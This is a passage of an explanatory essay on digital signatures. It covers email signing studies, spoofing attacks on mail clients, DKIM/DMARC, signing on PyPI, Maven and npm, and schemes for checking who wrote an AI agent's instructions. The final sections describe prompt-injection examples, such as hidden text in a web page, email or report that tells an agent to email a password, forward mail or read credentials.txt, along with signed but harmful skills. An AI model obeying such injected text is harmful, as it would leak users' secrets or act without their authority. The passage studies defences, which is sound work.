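Among the sellers, 33% of the Europeans and 20% of the Americans said they had received signed mail. The Europeans were also less likely to say that they didn't understand the terms (17% against 28%). But more Europeans thought they had received encrypted mail (16% against 7%), although Amazon's invoices were only signed. The groups did not differ significantly on which kinds of mail people ought to sign.

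About two-thirds of the people who had received signed invoices for more than a year didn't know it. One seller, who opened the invoices in Outlook Express by clicking a button, wrote, "I didn't even know there was a key". A fifth of the Americans, who got no signed mail from Amazon, also reported receiving some, either from other senders or because they misunderstood the question. Amazon's signatures may therefore have raised awareness by only 13 percentage points.

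Even those 13 points are uncertain. The 33% is about 29 of 88 people, so the margin of error is roughly ten points either way. The researchers also couldn't assign people to groups at random. The European sellers were younger and less educated on average, and some were Germans answering a questionnaire in English. A seller from Germany predicted that only educated and computer-savvy Germans would fill it in. If so, the true effect of the invoices was less than 13 points.

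### Should sellers sign anyway?

Garfinkel and colleagues concluded that banks, shops and other firms should start signing their mail to customers immediately, even if the customers wouldn't understand the signatures. Common mail programs already checked signatures automatically, and the researchers thought that passive exposure seemed to increase acceptance and trust. Signing was also cheap, since one certificate at $19.95 a year could sign any number of messages. Garfinkel later repeated the advice in *Digitally Signed Do-Not-Reply Email* for automated notices such as car registration renewal reminders. He argued that people can't reply to such a notice to ask whether it is genuine, and can only find out by following its instructions.

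The cost argument for signing is sound, but the trust argument is weaker. Two-thirds of the European sellers hadn't noticed the signatures. If people trust Amazon's mail more without checking which messages are signed, anyone who forges Amazon's mail benefits too. One respondent who used PGP objected that fraudsters can also get a signing key for a free email account, so a signature is meaningless unless the recipient compares the signer's address with the sender's.

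Soon after the paper appeared, the Financial Cryptography blog post *Digitally-Signed Mail in e-Commerce* (2005) raised a different objection. It praised the survey but rejected its main recommendation because the paper didn't explain what a digital signature meant. The post questioned whether merchants were supposed to accept unlimited liability for what they signed, or whether the signature only protected against forgery or network errors. It recommended that merchants not sign until somebody had worked out what they were promising. In the comments, its author suggested sending blank signed messages so that customers would receive the merchant's key without any signed text. Ian G (2005) continued the dispute on a mailing list that June in *Digital signatures have a big problem with meaning*. Lawyers had similar doubts, and Winn's *The Emperor's New Clothes* devotes a section to whether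 "signature" is a sensible metaphor for this technology.

Garfinkel's thesis gives several likely reasons why companies didn't sign their mail, including inertia, fear of confusing customers, and fear that a court would hold signed mail to a higher standard.

The objection seems too strong. A seller is already responsible for the invoices it sends, and Brooke and Paige explained that under English law even a plain email can conclude a contract. A signature adds evidence that the seller sent the message but doesn't change the seller's obligations. If someone stole the seller's key, though, that evidence could count against the seller. Garfinkel cites Bohm and colleagues, who argued in 2000 that no available technology let people keep a signing key secure under their sole control, as the European directive required for an "advanced" signature.

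A seller could clear up most of this confusion by publishing a sentence such as "Our signature means that we sent this message and nobody has altered it". Without one, readers have to guess, and nearly half of the respondents guessed that the signer "somehow" certifies the content.

### How mail programs show a signature

The S/MIME standards don't specify how a program should display a valid signature, so each vendor invented its own mark. In 2005, according to Garfinkel's thesis, Outlook Express showed a small red ribbon, while Apple's Mail added a line to the message header but gave users no way to see the certificate. AOL and Hotmail didn't support signatures and showed them as an unexplained attachment, so some recipients wrote back that they couldn't open it. Eudora displayed the certificate when the user clicked on the attachment but never checked the signature, although users could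 easily think from the window that it had.

In the coloured-border experiment, some participants opened the window with the certificate's details. They couldn't make sense of it, but many of them concluded that the certificate must be legitimate because the window showed so many numbers and letters.

False warnings also caused trouble. Garfinkel sent 6,226 signed messages over nine months and never encountered a malicious alteration. But mailing lists changed many messages, for instance by inserting an advertisement, and some virus scanners broke signatures by adding a line saying they had scanned the mail. Outlook Express checked whether the certificate was valid on the day of reading, not the day of signing, so a message that had passed the check would fail once the certificate expired, with a warning that the certificate "has expired or is not yet valid". Apple's Mail avoided these false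 alarms only because it didn't seem to check expiry on incoming mail.

Garfinkel and colleagues thought warnings about expired certificates and unknown authorities only confused most users. They proposed instead to warn people when a familiar sender's name or key changes, which is close to what the coloured borders did.

### Imitating the mark

So far, the problem has been people misreading accurate marks. *Johnny, you are fired!* (Müller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2019) tested whether an attacker could make a mail program show a valid signature from Alice on a message she never signed. The tests covered 25 widely used programs, of which 20 could check PGP signatures and 22 could check S/MIME, counting plug-ins. The attacks targeted mistakes in how programs checked signatures and displayed the results, not the cryptography itself. An attack counted as successful if the opened message looked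 just like a genuinely signed one.

| | PGP | S/MIME |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 20 | 22 |
| Programs in which at least one imitation succeeded | 14 | 15 |
| Programs that showed only "signed", without comparing signer and sender | 2 | 3 |
| Programs that showed the result inside the message, where a sender could draw the same mark | 5 | 4 |

The attacks in the third row are the ones the PGP user described in 2004. Charlie puts Alice's address in the From line and signs with his own key. Bob's program correctly confirms that somebody signed the message, and Bob assumes it was Alice. Seven other PGP programs compared the From address with the address on the signer's key, but Müller and colleagues could get around the comparison in four of them. Eleven showed the signer's identity directly, which they considered safe because the user can see who signed.

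In another kind of attack, Charlie needed one genuine signed message from Alice, perhaps from a public mailing list. He put it inside a new message so that the email program checked the signature on Alice's text but displayed his. In five PGP programs, including Thunderbird and Apple Mail with their plug-ins, the researchers could hide Alice's text completely. S/MIME programs resisted this better because all but one required the signature to cover the whole message.

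The researchers assumed a user who opened and read mail as usual, so they didn't expect awareness training to help. PortSwigger's *Just S/MIME and wave* (2019) quotes their conclusion that checking signatures and telling the user the result is "surprisingly hard". A contributor to the IETF OpenPGP mailing list took the findings as more evidence that bugs persist in little-used code. Garfinkel made much the same point in 2005 about the S/MIME bugs he found.

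*Spoofing OpenPGP and S/MIME Signatures in Emails (multiple clients)* (Brinkmann, 2019) publicly named the affected programs on 30 April 2019, and the team reported all its findings to the suppliers. The version numbers in the paper indicate that some flaws were fixed. A serious flaw affected GnuPG until version 2.2.8, and one affected Enigmail, Thunderbird's PGP plug-in, until version 2.0.7. The PGP plug-in for the mail program Airmail accepted even invalid signatures until version 1.0 (9). The programs have changed a great deal since then, so the counts in the table don't describe today's software.

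A single supplier couldn't fix everything, though. Ordinary PGP and S/MIME signatures don't cover the From and Subject lines. Few programs supported the extensions that do, and those that supported the PGP extension still accepted mail without it.

Low use of signing also limits how mail programs can improve the way they display signatures. Müller and colleagues note that web browsers increasingly show no mark for a secure site and warn only when something is wrong. That is safer, because an attacker gains nothing by imitating a mark that doesn't exist. But mail programs can't do the same while most mail is unsigned, because they would have to warn about nearly every message.

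### When a program does the checking

People make two opposite errors with signatures. Some, like most of the European sellers, don't notice whether a message is signed. Others notice the signature and conclude that the message must be true or safe. An AI agent that obeys only signed instructions needs a program to check every message, and this affects the two errors differently.

A program that checks signatures won't overlook them as a human reader might. It checks every message with the same care, and a picture of a signature ribbon inside a message has no effect on it. But the mail programs that Müller and colleagues tested also checked signatures automatically, and some of them confirmed only that somebody had signed something. An agent that relied on such a check would follow instructions signed by anyone, not just by an accepted author. The checking program has to confirm that the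 signer is the accepted author, and it should pass the agent only the text that the signature covers.

The agent must also receive the result of the check in a way that no sender can imitate. GnuPG's serious flaw was a failure to ensure this. GnuPG reports its results to other programs as lines of text, and with a common optional setting, an attacker could insert a false report of a valid signature among those lines, which the mail program would act on. An agent's language model would be open to the same attack if it learned about signatures from the text it was reading, because Charlie could type "signature verified" at the top of his message.

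With an agent, the person who writes its rules, rather than the reader, can make the other error of treating signed mail as safe. Someone who writes the rule "obey any instruction that an accepted author has signed" has decided in advance that everything Alice signs is safe to carry out. Suppose Alice means to pay a supplier €5,000 but types €50,000 and signs the message. Bob knows roughly what this supplier charges and would probably phone her. The agent would pay unless someone had given it a limit. The same rule would let an agent load a signed but harmful skill.

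Bob may misjudge one message on a busy afternoon and get the next one right, while a mistake in the rule affects every message it covers until somebody notices. But people can discuss a rule, test it on old mail and correct it once for everyone, which they can't do with Bob's attention.

The person who writes the rules also has to make decisions that Bob used to make as problems came up. If the agent rejects every message whose certificate has expired, it will ignore messages from honest suppliers who forgot to renew. If it accepts them, a thief can use a stolen key for longer. The agent also needs a rule for messages in which a mailing list has altered Alice's text.

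Alice may sign text that she has never seen. A companion paper, *Re: What's Up Johnny?* (Müller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2019), showed that an attacker could send someone a harmless-looking email containing hidden text. If the recipient signed a reply that quoted the email, the signature also covered the hidden text, which could become visible when somebody else opened the message. Across all the attacks in the paper, most of which concerned encryption, 17 of 19 PGP programs and 21 of 22 S/MIME programs were vulnerable to at least one. A human reader might wonder why Alice was asking for something odd below her reply, but an agent would find a valid signature from an accepted author over the whole text.

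Anyone who sets up such an agent therefore faces the question that the blog put to the merchants in 2005. Amazon could sign its invoices without saying what the signature promised, because a human seller read each one and decided what to do. If an agent acts on Alice's signature without asking anyone, her firm has to decide beforehand what her signature commits the firm to.

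## Where signing did spread, and who keeps the list there

Most of the signers described so far acted alone and by choice. Signing has become routine in a few places where an organisation signs on other people's behalf or refuses unsigned items. Large employers, email domains and some software registries (public sites from which developers download reusable code) do this. The best-documented failure is the Python Package Index (PyPI), which accepted PGP signatures for years and then dropped them. The cases differ in who holds the private key, who keeps the list of accepted signers, whether signing is compulsory, and what happens to an unsigned item.

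### Inside one employer

When a large firm's IT department creates Alice's account, the same process can issue her S/MIME certificate and add it to the company directory. The US Department of Defense puts its staff's keys on the Common Access Card, a smart card they also use to log in. The card computes the signature, so the private key never has to be copied to a laptop. When Alice leaves, the firm closes her account, takes back any smart card and revokes the certificate. It would do most of this even if nobody signed email, because it doesn't want former staff in its systems.

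The employer therefore handles nearly all the tasks that novices failed at in the usability studies. Clark and colleagues write that software can fetch public keys within a single organisation with the user barely noticing, and that complications start when mail passes between countless organisations that don't coordinate.

Grace, the supplier, is outside Alice's organisation. Her mail program doesn't normally accept the private certificate authority of Alice's employer, so she sees a warning on a valid signature. She can add that authority by hand, but then her program will accept every certificate the employer issues. To encrypt a reply she also needs Alice's certificate, and outsiders usually can't search the employer's directory. Brooke and Paige had a similar problem as outsiders when they could not reach a public-sector body's list of revoked certificates.

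An on-site authority isn't enough by itself, given the 2.8% at Leibniz University Hannover. An employer can also set every mail program to sign by default or order staff to sign. A university is only loosely comparable to an employer, because it has many students who come and go and use their own computers, but the comparison suggests that these measures matter at least as much as having the authority.

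The personnel department knows when Alice moves from finance to sales, but even with an employer's directory, somebody would still have to pass that on to Bob's agent.

### Signing by the domain

Domain signing under the DKIM standard requires no work from Alice, because her firm makes one key pair for the whole domain.

1. The firm publishes the public key in the domain name system, the directory that computers already use to find the firm's servers.
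2. When Alice sends a message, the firm's mail server computes a digest of the parts it wants to protect, such as the text and the From line, and signs it with the domain's private key.
3. The server adds a header containing the signature and the name of the domain whose key it used.
4. Bob's mail server reads that name, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

DKIM alone would not stop Charlie. He could put Alice's address in the From line and have his own server sign the message for his own domain. Bob's server would fetch the key for Charlie's domain, and the signature would pass. Some mail programs made the same mistake with personal signatures when they confirmed only that somebody had signed.

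DMARC, a later standard, closes this gap by comparing the domains. It also uses SPF, in which a domain publishes the internet addresses of the servers that may send its mail. A message passes DMARC if at least one of two things is true:

- the DKIM signature is valid, and the signing domain matches the domain in the From line; or
- the SPF check succeeds, and the domain it checked matches the domain in the From line.

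Charlie's message fails both tests. Alice's firm also publishes a policy in which it tells receivers whether to take no action on a failure, treat the message as suspicious, or reject it. Receivers can send the firm reports of what passed and failed, so it can find a misconfigured server or learn that someone is forging its name.

Each domain publishes its own key, and Bob's server looks it up when mail arrives, so nobody has to keep a list of accepted keys. If the firm replaces its key, it changes one record, and Bob never sees a warning like the one Grace's new laptop caused. The lookup works because the domain name system already records who controls each domain. The result is only as reliable as that system. Clark and colleagues point out that an attacker who can tamper with an unprotected lookup can supply a false key.

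Adoption was patchy for years. The measurement studies that Clark and colleagues reviewed in 2018 found that the biggest providers used SPF and DKIM while many smaller organisations lagged. Few receiving servers rejected messages with invalid DKIM signatures, so senders gained little by signing, much like Alice when nobody checked her S/MIME signature.

In February 2024 Google began requiring anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to set up SPF and DKIM and publish a DMARC policy, and Yahoo introduced similar rules. A sender that ignores them risks having its mail blocked or filtered as spam. Google accepts even the mildest DMARC policy, which asks receivers to do nothing about messages that fail. A few companies that handle a large share of the world's mail could impose these rules on their own, without millions of readers having to learn to look for a mark.

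In exchange, the signature no longer identifies the writer. The firm's server normally makes Alice log in before it accepts her mail, but the recipient can't verify how it did so. If Charlie steals her password and writes from her account, the server signs his message too. An agent told to obey all mail that passes DMARC for Bob's own firm would take orders from every employee and anyone who had broken into an employee's mailbox.

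Forwarding can also break a DKIM signature, for example when a mailing list adds a footer. Another standard, ARC, therefore lets the list's server record which checks the message passed on arrival and sign that record. Bob's server then has to decide whether to trust the list's server.

### PGP on the Python Package Index

In software signing, unlike email, the same technology has been used under opposite rules. PyPI let authors upload a PGP signature with each file until 23 May 2023. *Removing PGP from PyPI* (Stufft, 2023) gave the administrators' reasons for stopping. Over the previous three years, people had uploaded about 50,000 signatures, made with 1,069 keys. About 30% of the keys were missing from the major public key servers. Nearly half of the rest couldn't be verified in any useful way, for example because they had expired or were never properly tied to a name. Users could still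 tell who had signed from only 36% of all the keys, or about 385. Even if those keys had made all the signatures, they would have covered only 0.3% of the files.

Nobody kept a list of accepted signers. Python's standard installer, pip, did not check PGP signatures and installed unsigned packages the same way as signed ones. To check a signature, a user had to find the author's key, decide whether it was genuine and run GnuPG by hand.

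PyPI's administrators may have caused some of this failure. In the Python forum thread *GPG Signature support removed from PyPI*, one participant objected that low use partly reflected repeated signals that the feature could disappear at any time. The administrators had already removed signatures from PyPI's web pages in 2018, and package authors have little reason to build a feature into their release process if they expect it to be removed. The objection is a fair reason not to treat the 0.3% as a measure of what authors wanted, but it doesn't explain why most of the keys in use were defective.

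### The same signatures under a rule

Maven Central, the main registry for Java packages, has required PGP signatures since 2005. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared it with PyPI; Docker Hub, which distributes container images (programs packaged with everything they need to run); and Hugging Face, which distributes AI models. The study looked at packages with at least five versions and tested whether each signature still verified. The last column below is the product of the two before it, except for Hugging Face, where it comes from the underlying counts.

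| Registry | Rule on signing | Signed in 2023 | Valid, of those signed | Signed and valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Compulsory | 97.1% | 72.9% | 70.8% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with its own signing tool | 1.0% | 100% | 1.0% |
| PyPI | Optional, discouraged from 2018, ended in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Hugging Face | No stated policy | 0.1% | 23.9% | 0.01% |

Maven Central's signing rate was hundreds of times PyPI's, although both used PGP signatures with the same awkward keys. Java authors cope with PGP's difficulties when the registry rejects unsigned packages. Maven Central waives this rule for some packages that it takes in from other registries, which accounts for most of the 2.9% without signatures.

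The rule was less effective at producing signatures that anyone could check. More than a quarter of Maven Central's 2023 signatures failed, nearly always because of a problem with the key. The test counted a signature as failed if its key had expired by the time of measurement, even if the author had signed before the expiry date. Signatures with expired keys made up 15.0% of the 2023 total. Over the whole study, 16.8% of the Maven Central signatures whose keys had expired were made after the expiry date, so they satisfied the rule without ever being valid. If that share also holds for 2023, counting the other expired-key signatures as valid raises the valid share from 72.9% to about 85%.

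Missing keys also became a bigger problem on Maven Central from the end of 2019, a few months after the flood of junk signatures that hastened the decline of the old key servers. Schorlemmer and colleagues don't connect the two, and the timing may be coincidence.

Docker Hub showed the opposite pattern. Only 1% of its images were signed, but every signature was good because its tool creates the keys and signatures and won't upload a bad one.

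Maven Central's rule is older than the data, so nobody can compare signing before and after it. Schorlemmer and colleagues therefore also tested for changes around particular events. Signing on PyPI fell after the 2018 decision to discourage it, and signing on Docker Hub rose after a 2019 update that showed users more information about images. They found no effect from widely reported attacks, including the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which intruders hid malicious code in updates to network-management software. The tests are rough, since they also showed a significant change on Docker Hub after PyPI's 2018 decision, which can hardly have been the cause. But the gap between Maven Central and the rest is large enough to be clear without them.

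Schorlemmer and colleagues also found that authors who sign once tend to keep signing. On PyPI, 1.25% of all files had a signature, compared with 42.6% of files in packages that had already been signed at least once. On Docker Hub the figures were 2.5% and 88.3%. They take this as evidence that getting started is the main obstacle. Part of the difference must come from who chooses to sign, since those people would probably have been diligent anyway. Still, their interpretation fits the Hannover data.

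### A login in place of a key

PyPI's replacement for PGP removes the long-term key. It combines two systems. Trusted publishing lets a project's automated release process upload packages without a stored password, and Sigstore, a free public signing service, issues certificates that last only long enough to sign. Together they work like this:

1. The project's owner tells PyPI once which automated process may publish the package, such as a particular release script in a particular repository on GitHub, the code-hosting site.
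2. At each release, GitHub runs the script and gives it a short-lived signed token that identifies the repository and the script.
3. The script makes a new key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore, which returns a certificate naming the repository and the script.
4. The script signs an attestation, a short statement containing the file's name and digest, and uploads it with the file.
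5. PyPI checks the token, the signature and the name in the certificate against the owner's entry, and then publishes the file and the attestation.

Nobody has to back up a key, renew it or revoke it. Trail of Bits, the security firm that helped PyPI build attestations, insisted that they be on by default so that authors wouldn't have to decide to sign (*Attestations*, 2024). According to PyPI (2024), a project gets them without any change if it publishes from GitHub's automation service, through trusted publishing, using the standard upload script.

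PyPI now has an unusually well-designed list of accepted signers. The project's owner writes the entry and has a direct interest in getting it right, because a wrong entry stops the next release. Each entry also permits only one process to publish one package, whereas a key on Bob's PGP keyring has no limits.

PyPI (2025) reported that by the end of 2025 more than 50,000 projects were using trusted publishing, and 17% of the year's uploads included an attestation, compared with the 0.2% of files that had a PGP signature in 2023. The 17% overstates adoption across projects because busy projects upload more often. Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, checked the latest release of each package on PyPI and three other registries, and found attestations on only 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry. Most packages on these registries come from people who rarely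 publish, and they aren't affected by a default in a tool they don't use.

The best evidence on what users think of the new method is *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which reports interviews with 17 security practitioners from 13 companies. Thirteen of the practitioners said their organisations used Sigstore. Eight praised its ease of use, and one said it took one command to sign and another to verify. Several were glad they no longer had to create and distribute keys.

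Their complaints were of a new kind. Sigstore records each signature in a public log that nobody can alter without detection, and five of the 17 thought this unsuitable for private work because it could reveal details of unreleased software. Others ran into the free service's limits on the number of signatures, or found the instructions for running a private copy inadequate. The four whose organisations had not adopted Sigstore mostly gave organisational reasons, such as a policy against relying on outside software for sensitive work. Hardly anyone mentioned monitoring the log for unauthorised signatures, although this is how a project would discover that someone else was signing in its name.

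The sample leaned toward Sigstore. Kalu and colleagues began recruiting through a committee that runs a related signing project, and some participants had contributed to Sigstore or worked with its founders. A follow-up survey meant to test the findings more widely produced seven usable responses. The study is good evidence that identity-based signing solves key-management problems for experts, but it provides little evidence about ordinary office workers.

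Identity-based signing also shares a weakness with domain signing. A PyPI attestation names a repository and a script, so anyone who can change that script can publish under the project's name with a valid signature. LWN points out that Sigstore replaces the web of trust with central authorities and relies on a handful of login providers. If GitHub made a mistake about who was logged in, Sigstore would certify the wrong identity.

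### Who checks at installation

When PyPI introduced attestations in November 2024, pip did not check them. PyPI checked each one on upload, but users had to trust that it had done so honestly. Trail of Bits called this unacceptable as a final state and proposed that installers trust a signer's identity on first use, then stop if a package's signer changed or its attestation disappeared. Python has since gained a standard lock file, which records exactly which files a project installs and can also hold this information. The blog post *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* explains that, after malicious releases of one Python project, people with such a file would have noticed something odd if the project had used attestations.

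JavaScript developers have gone further. Since November 2025, the installer pnpm has offered an optional rule that refuses any release with weaker evidence of its origin than an earlier release of the same package. An attacker who steals a developer's password and uploads by hand would usually leave weaker evidence than the project's automated process. Someone published two malicious versions of axios, a very widely used package, this way in March 2026.

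Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, tested the rule on the 1,000 most downloaded packages in npm, the JavaScript registry. The rule blocked 16 of them, none because of an attack. One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 blocks. It was a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand for people still using an old version. Of the 4,516 public projects that Santos-Grueiro found using the rule, 994 had written an exception for that release. Among packages chosen at random from those recently updated, the rule blocked 7.6%.

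The rule's benefit was also limited, because it needs earlier evidence to compare with, and only 17.5% of the attacked packages in a census of npm malware had any. It flagged 17 of the 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed from known attacks, but in 15 of those cases the attackers had enough access to add the evidence and pass. Refusing any release less than a day old would have kept out 36 of the 41 without using signatures. A delay works only because somebody else finds the malware in the meantime, so not everyone can rely on it instead of checking.

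A stricter version remembered the exact identity in each signing certificate and raised an alert if it changed. It did worse, raising an alert on 75.8% of the packages with at least two such signatures. The certificate usually names the branch or version tag from which the project built the release, so an ordinary new version can look like a new signer. These packages release regularly, and a less exact comparison would cause fewer alarms. But somebody has to choose which parts of an identity should stay the same, which wasn't necessary when the program only compared keys.

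### The cases side by side

| Case | Who holds the private key | Who keeps the list of signers | Is signing compulsory? | What happens to an unsigned item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S/MIME inside a large employer | The employee, on a card or managed computer | The IT department, with the staff accounts | If the employer says so | The employer decides; often the reader |
| S/MIME at Hannover | The user | The university's authority | No | Delivered as usual |
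| Domain signing | The mail server | Each domain publishes its own key | In effect, for bulk senders to the large providers | The receiver may block it or treat it as spam |
| PGP on PyPI, until 2023 | The author | Nobody | No | Installed as usual |
| PGP on Maven Central | The author | Nobody, unless a user makes a list | Yes | Refused at upload, with some exceptions |
| Docker Hub's signing tool | A service run with the registry | The same service | No | Installed as usual |
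| Attestations on PyPI | Nobody for longer than one release | The project's owner, in PyPI's settings | No, but on by default for the commonest automated route | Accepted, and usually installed as usual |

Signing reached most items only where people didn't have to choose it, either because a machine signed automatically or because a gatekeeper rejected unsigned items. Easy tools helped people sign correctly, but even with them, 99% of the images on Docker Hub were unsigned.

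The lists that stay up to date come from records that somebody keeps for another reason. An employer has to know who works there, and a firm has to keep its domain records correct or its website and email stop working. A PyPI project owner who moves to a new repository must change the entry before publishing the next release. PGP key rings had no second purpose, so neglecting one caused no trouble until an attack.

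Two cases fit only half of this. Hannover had a central authority but very little signing, so a maintained list doesn't make people sign. Maven Central has signatures on nearly every file but no shared list, because its rule requires a signature but doesn't specify whose. Developers who download a Java package can confirm that some key signed it, but must work out for themselves whether that key belongs to the author.

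## How signed-instruction schemes for AI agents check an author

Maven Central at least rejects unsigned packages, while many AI agents load instructions without checking where they came from. In *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 11 open-source agents, eight of them with more than 10,000 GitHub stars. All 11 could load skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that teach an agent a task. In every case, the skill's text reached the model with no validation and no record of its source. One of the 11, the personal assistant OpenClaw, copies downloaded skills straight into its working folder without a signature check, according to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026).

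Researchers have proposed several designs that check an instruction's author. They differ in what the signature covers, who signs, whether ordinary code or the language model checks the signature, and where the list of accepted signers comes from.

### A code word in place of a key

In Suo's Signed-Prompt, from January 2024, the application replaces a sensitive command with a string that nobody would type by chance. Suo used "toeowx" for "delete". The design works like this:

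1. Bob types "Please delete this file".
2. A program called the encoder rewrites this as "Please toeowx this file".
3. The application adds whatever else the agent has to read, such as Charlie's email, without passing it through the encoder.
4. A specially adjusted language model turns "toeowx" into the system command that deletes files. It turns an ordinary "delete" into a different command, which only produces an error.
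5. The surrounding program carries out the first command and ignores the second.

Language models did both the rewriting and the checking. ChatGPT-4, instructed to act as the encoder, made the right substitution in every direct request and in 96.67% of requests that only hinted at deletion. Suo then tested two models adjusted to do the checking. No attack succeeded against either, but the smaller one carried out only 73.34% of genuine commands in the multilingual group.

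The attacks were plain requests to delete something, phrased in various ways and languages. They didn't include attempts to get the model to reveal the code word or issue the real command directly. The groups were also small, about 30 requests each judging by the percentages. With no successes in 30 attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 10%.

The code word has to stay secret, but it appears in the text the model reads, so anything that gets the model to repeat its input can reveal the word. A key pair avoids this problem because the program that checks a signature needs only the public key.

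### Labels that the application attaches

Later designs moved the check out of the language model. In *Encrypted Prompt* (Chan, 2025), the user's device attaches a list of current permissions to each request. The permissions can depend on circumstances, such as whether the user has entered their password in the last five minutes. The model can propose any action, but ordinary code on the server runs only the actions the permissions allow.

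In Chan's example, a request for a chicken sandwich recipe leads an agent to a web page with a hidden instruction to email Bob's password to a stranger, and the model tries to follow it. The server lets the agent read the page but blocks the email, which needs a higher permission than Bob's device granted.

To detect tampering, Chan's design sends a public key along with the permissions, and the server checks that it matches a private key the server holds. With an ordinary signature, the sender would hold the private key and the server would use the public key to check the signature. Chan illustrates the design with scenarios and gives no measurements. The main limitation, which Chan acknowledges, is that an injected action still goes through if the permissions cover it. For example, if Bob had just entered his password to send a different email, the recipe page's injected action might have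 succeeded.

*A2AS* (Neelou, Novikov and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader framework, with contributors from Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and other companies. The application wraps each piece of text in a tag that shows whether it came from the user or a tool, and adds an integrity hash computed from the text, its origin and other request details. Code can recompute the hash before the model reads the text and reject anything that has changed.

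The hash shows that the text hasn't changed since the application wrapped it, but not that its author was entitled to give instructions. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant fetches 1,337 emails, and one of them tells it to forward mail to an attacker. The application wraps and hashes the whole batch, just as it did the user's own request, so the attacker's sentence arrives with a valid hash. A separate paragraph in the prompt tells the model to treat the tagged text as untrusted, which should stop it from obeying the attacker. The model still has to decide correctly, though, and Neelou and colleagues acknowledge that some models may misread such paragraphs or follow them only in part.

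The paper mentions linking prompts to company identities as a possible extension. Its evaluation describes three attacks and explains how each part of the framework would help, but leaves benchmarks to later work.

### Prompts that carry their descent

Agents also write instructions for themselves. If Bob asks for an analysis of quarterly sales, the agent may turn this into "search the fourth-quarter report for revenue" and then into further steps. A sentence that Charlie has hidden in the report can also produce a step, and nothing then distinguishes that step from the ones that came from Bob's request.

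Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, attach a record of descent to every such step. Each prompt contains its own text, a policy, and the text and signature of both the prompt it came from and Bob's original request. The policy lists what the step may use and what it must not touch. When the agent derives a new prompt, the new policy combines three others:

- allowed = what the parent prompt, the tool and the organisation all allow;
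- denied = what any of the three denies.

Suppose Bob's request allows sales reports and customer reviews but denies anything with "credential" in its name. The search tool allows all documents, and the firm denies payroll files. The next prompt may then use sales reports and reviews, but not credentials or payroll files. Later prompts can lose permissions but never gain them.

Ordinary code makes the check each time the agent tries to use a tool:

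1. It looks up the agent's public key in a registry.
2. It verifies the signature on the request, and refuses if it is invalid.
3. It combines the policies.
4. It refuses if the combined policy denies the resource or doesn't allow it.
5. Otherwise it runs the tool and signs the result.

In the paper's example, a document contains a hidden instruction to search a file called credentials.txt. If the agent is fooled, it writes and signs a prompt for that search. The signature is valid because the agent did write the prompt, so the request passes step 2, but it fails at step 4. If the hidden instruction had asked for a different sales report, the request would have passed every step. The paper also describes an optional check in which a language model scores how far a step has drifted from the original request, but the score is only advisory. According to the paper, the method does not "verify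 intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions".

Bob doesn't need a key in this design. He logs in, and the agent drafts the first policy from his role and the firm's rules, then signs it with its own key. The registry lists agents, and Rajagopalan and Rao assume that attackers cannot compromise it.

They report detecting 100% of attacks in six categories, with no false positives and 1.8% overhead. They postponed full evaluation details until the paper's acceptance, so it is unclear how many attacks and legitimate requests they tested. They consider policy writing their biggest limitation, since their code enforces a bad policy as strictly as a good one.

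### Signed skills and a locked list

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a list of accepted signers. It covers agent skills, which often come from people other than the user. Metere's main claim is that a valid signature should never be enough to make a skill trusted, because it shows that a signer once endorsed the skill but not that the skill works as described.

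A signed skill consists of its content, a manifest that describes it, and a signature over both. The manifest has five required fields:

- a label for how sensitive the skill is, on a scale the firm chooses;
- the capabilities it needs, such as reading a folder, posting to an outside channel or making a payment;
- the identifier of the signer's key;
- a version number, so that the agent's host program can refuse an old version once it has seen a newer one;
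- a verification level, which records how thoroughly somebody has checked the skill's behaviour.

Each entry in the list of accepted signers, which Metere calls the trust root, holds one public key, its identifier and the signer's clearance, meaning the most sensitive label the signer may put on a skill. The host program sets up the list at start-up, before it reads any skill, model output or network traffic, and then locks it until the program restarts. An agent compromised by prompt injection therefore can't add Charlie's key.

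Ordinary code then puts each skill through seven steps before the model sees any of it. If a check fails, the skill doesn't load.

1. Read the manifest, and reject it if a required field is missing or a field is unknown.
2. Find the signer in the list.
3. Verify the signature over the manifest and the content.
4. Check that the label doesn't exceed the signer's clearance.
5. Check that the label doesn't exceed the clearance of the person operating the agent.
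6. Check that the signer has the right to claim this verification level.
7. Register the skill's capabilities with the gate, the code that every later action has to pass through.

### One skill that loads and one that doesn't

Suppose Bob's firm uses three labels, from least to most sensitive: Public, Internal and Confidential. Bob operates the agent and has Confidential clearance. Carol may sign skills up to Confidential, and Frank may sign up to Internal. Both may claim the verification level "declared", which means the signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its stated capabilities. Carol signs a skill that pays invoices after matching them to orders, and labels it Internal. Frank signs a payroll skill and labels it Confidential.

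| Step | Carol's invoice skill | Frank's payroll skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manifest complete | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Signer in the list | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Signature valid | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Label within signer's clearance | Yes, Internal is below Confidential | No, Confidential is above Internal |
| 5. Label within Bob's clearance | Yes | Not reached |
| 6. Level the signer may claim | Yes | Not reached |
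| 7. Capabilities registered | Folder access and payments | Not reached |

Frank's skill fails even though his key is genuine, his signature is valid and the firm knows him. PGP's key ring has no equivalent of step 4.

But Frank could label the same payroll skill Internal, sign it again and pass every step. Clearance limits how sensitive a label Frank may use, not what his skills may do, because Metere took the system from military rules for keeping secrets. An Internal skill can declare payments just as a Confidential one can, and Frank's entry doesn't limit which capabilities he may approve. For Alice's payment request, the firm would need another field stating what each signer may authorise. Metere's definition of an entry also omits the verification level that each signer may claim, although step 6 depends on it.

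### What the signature buys

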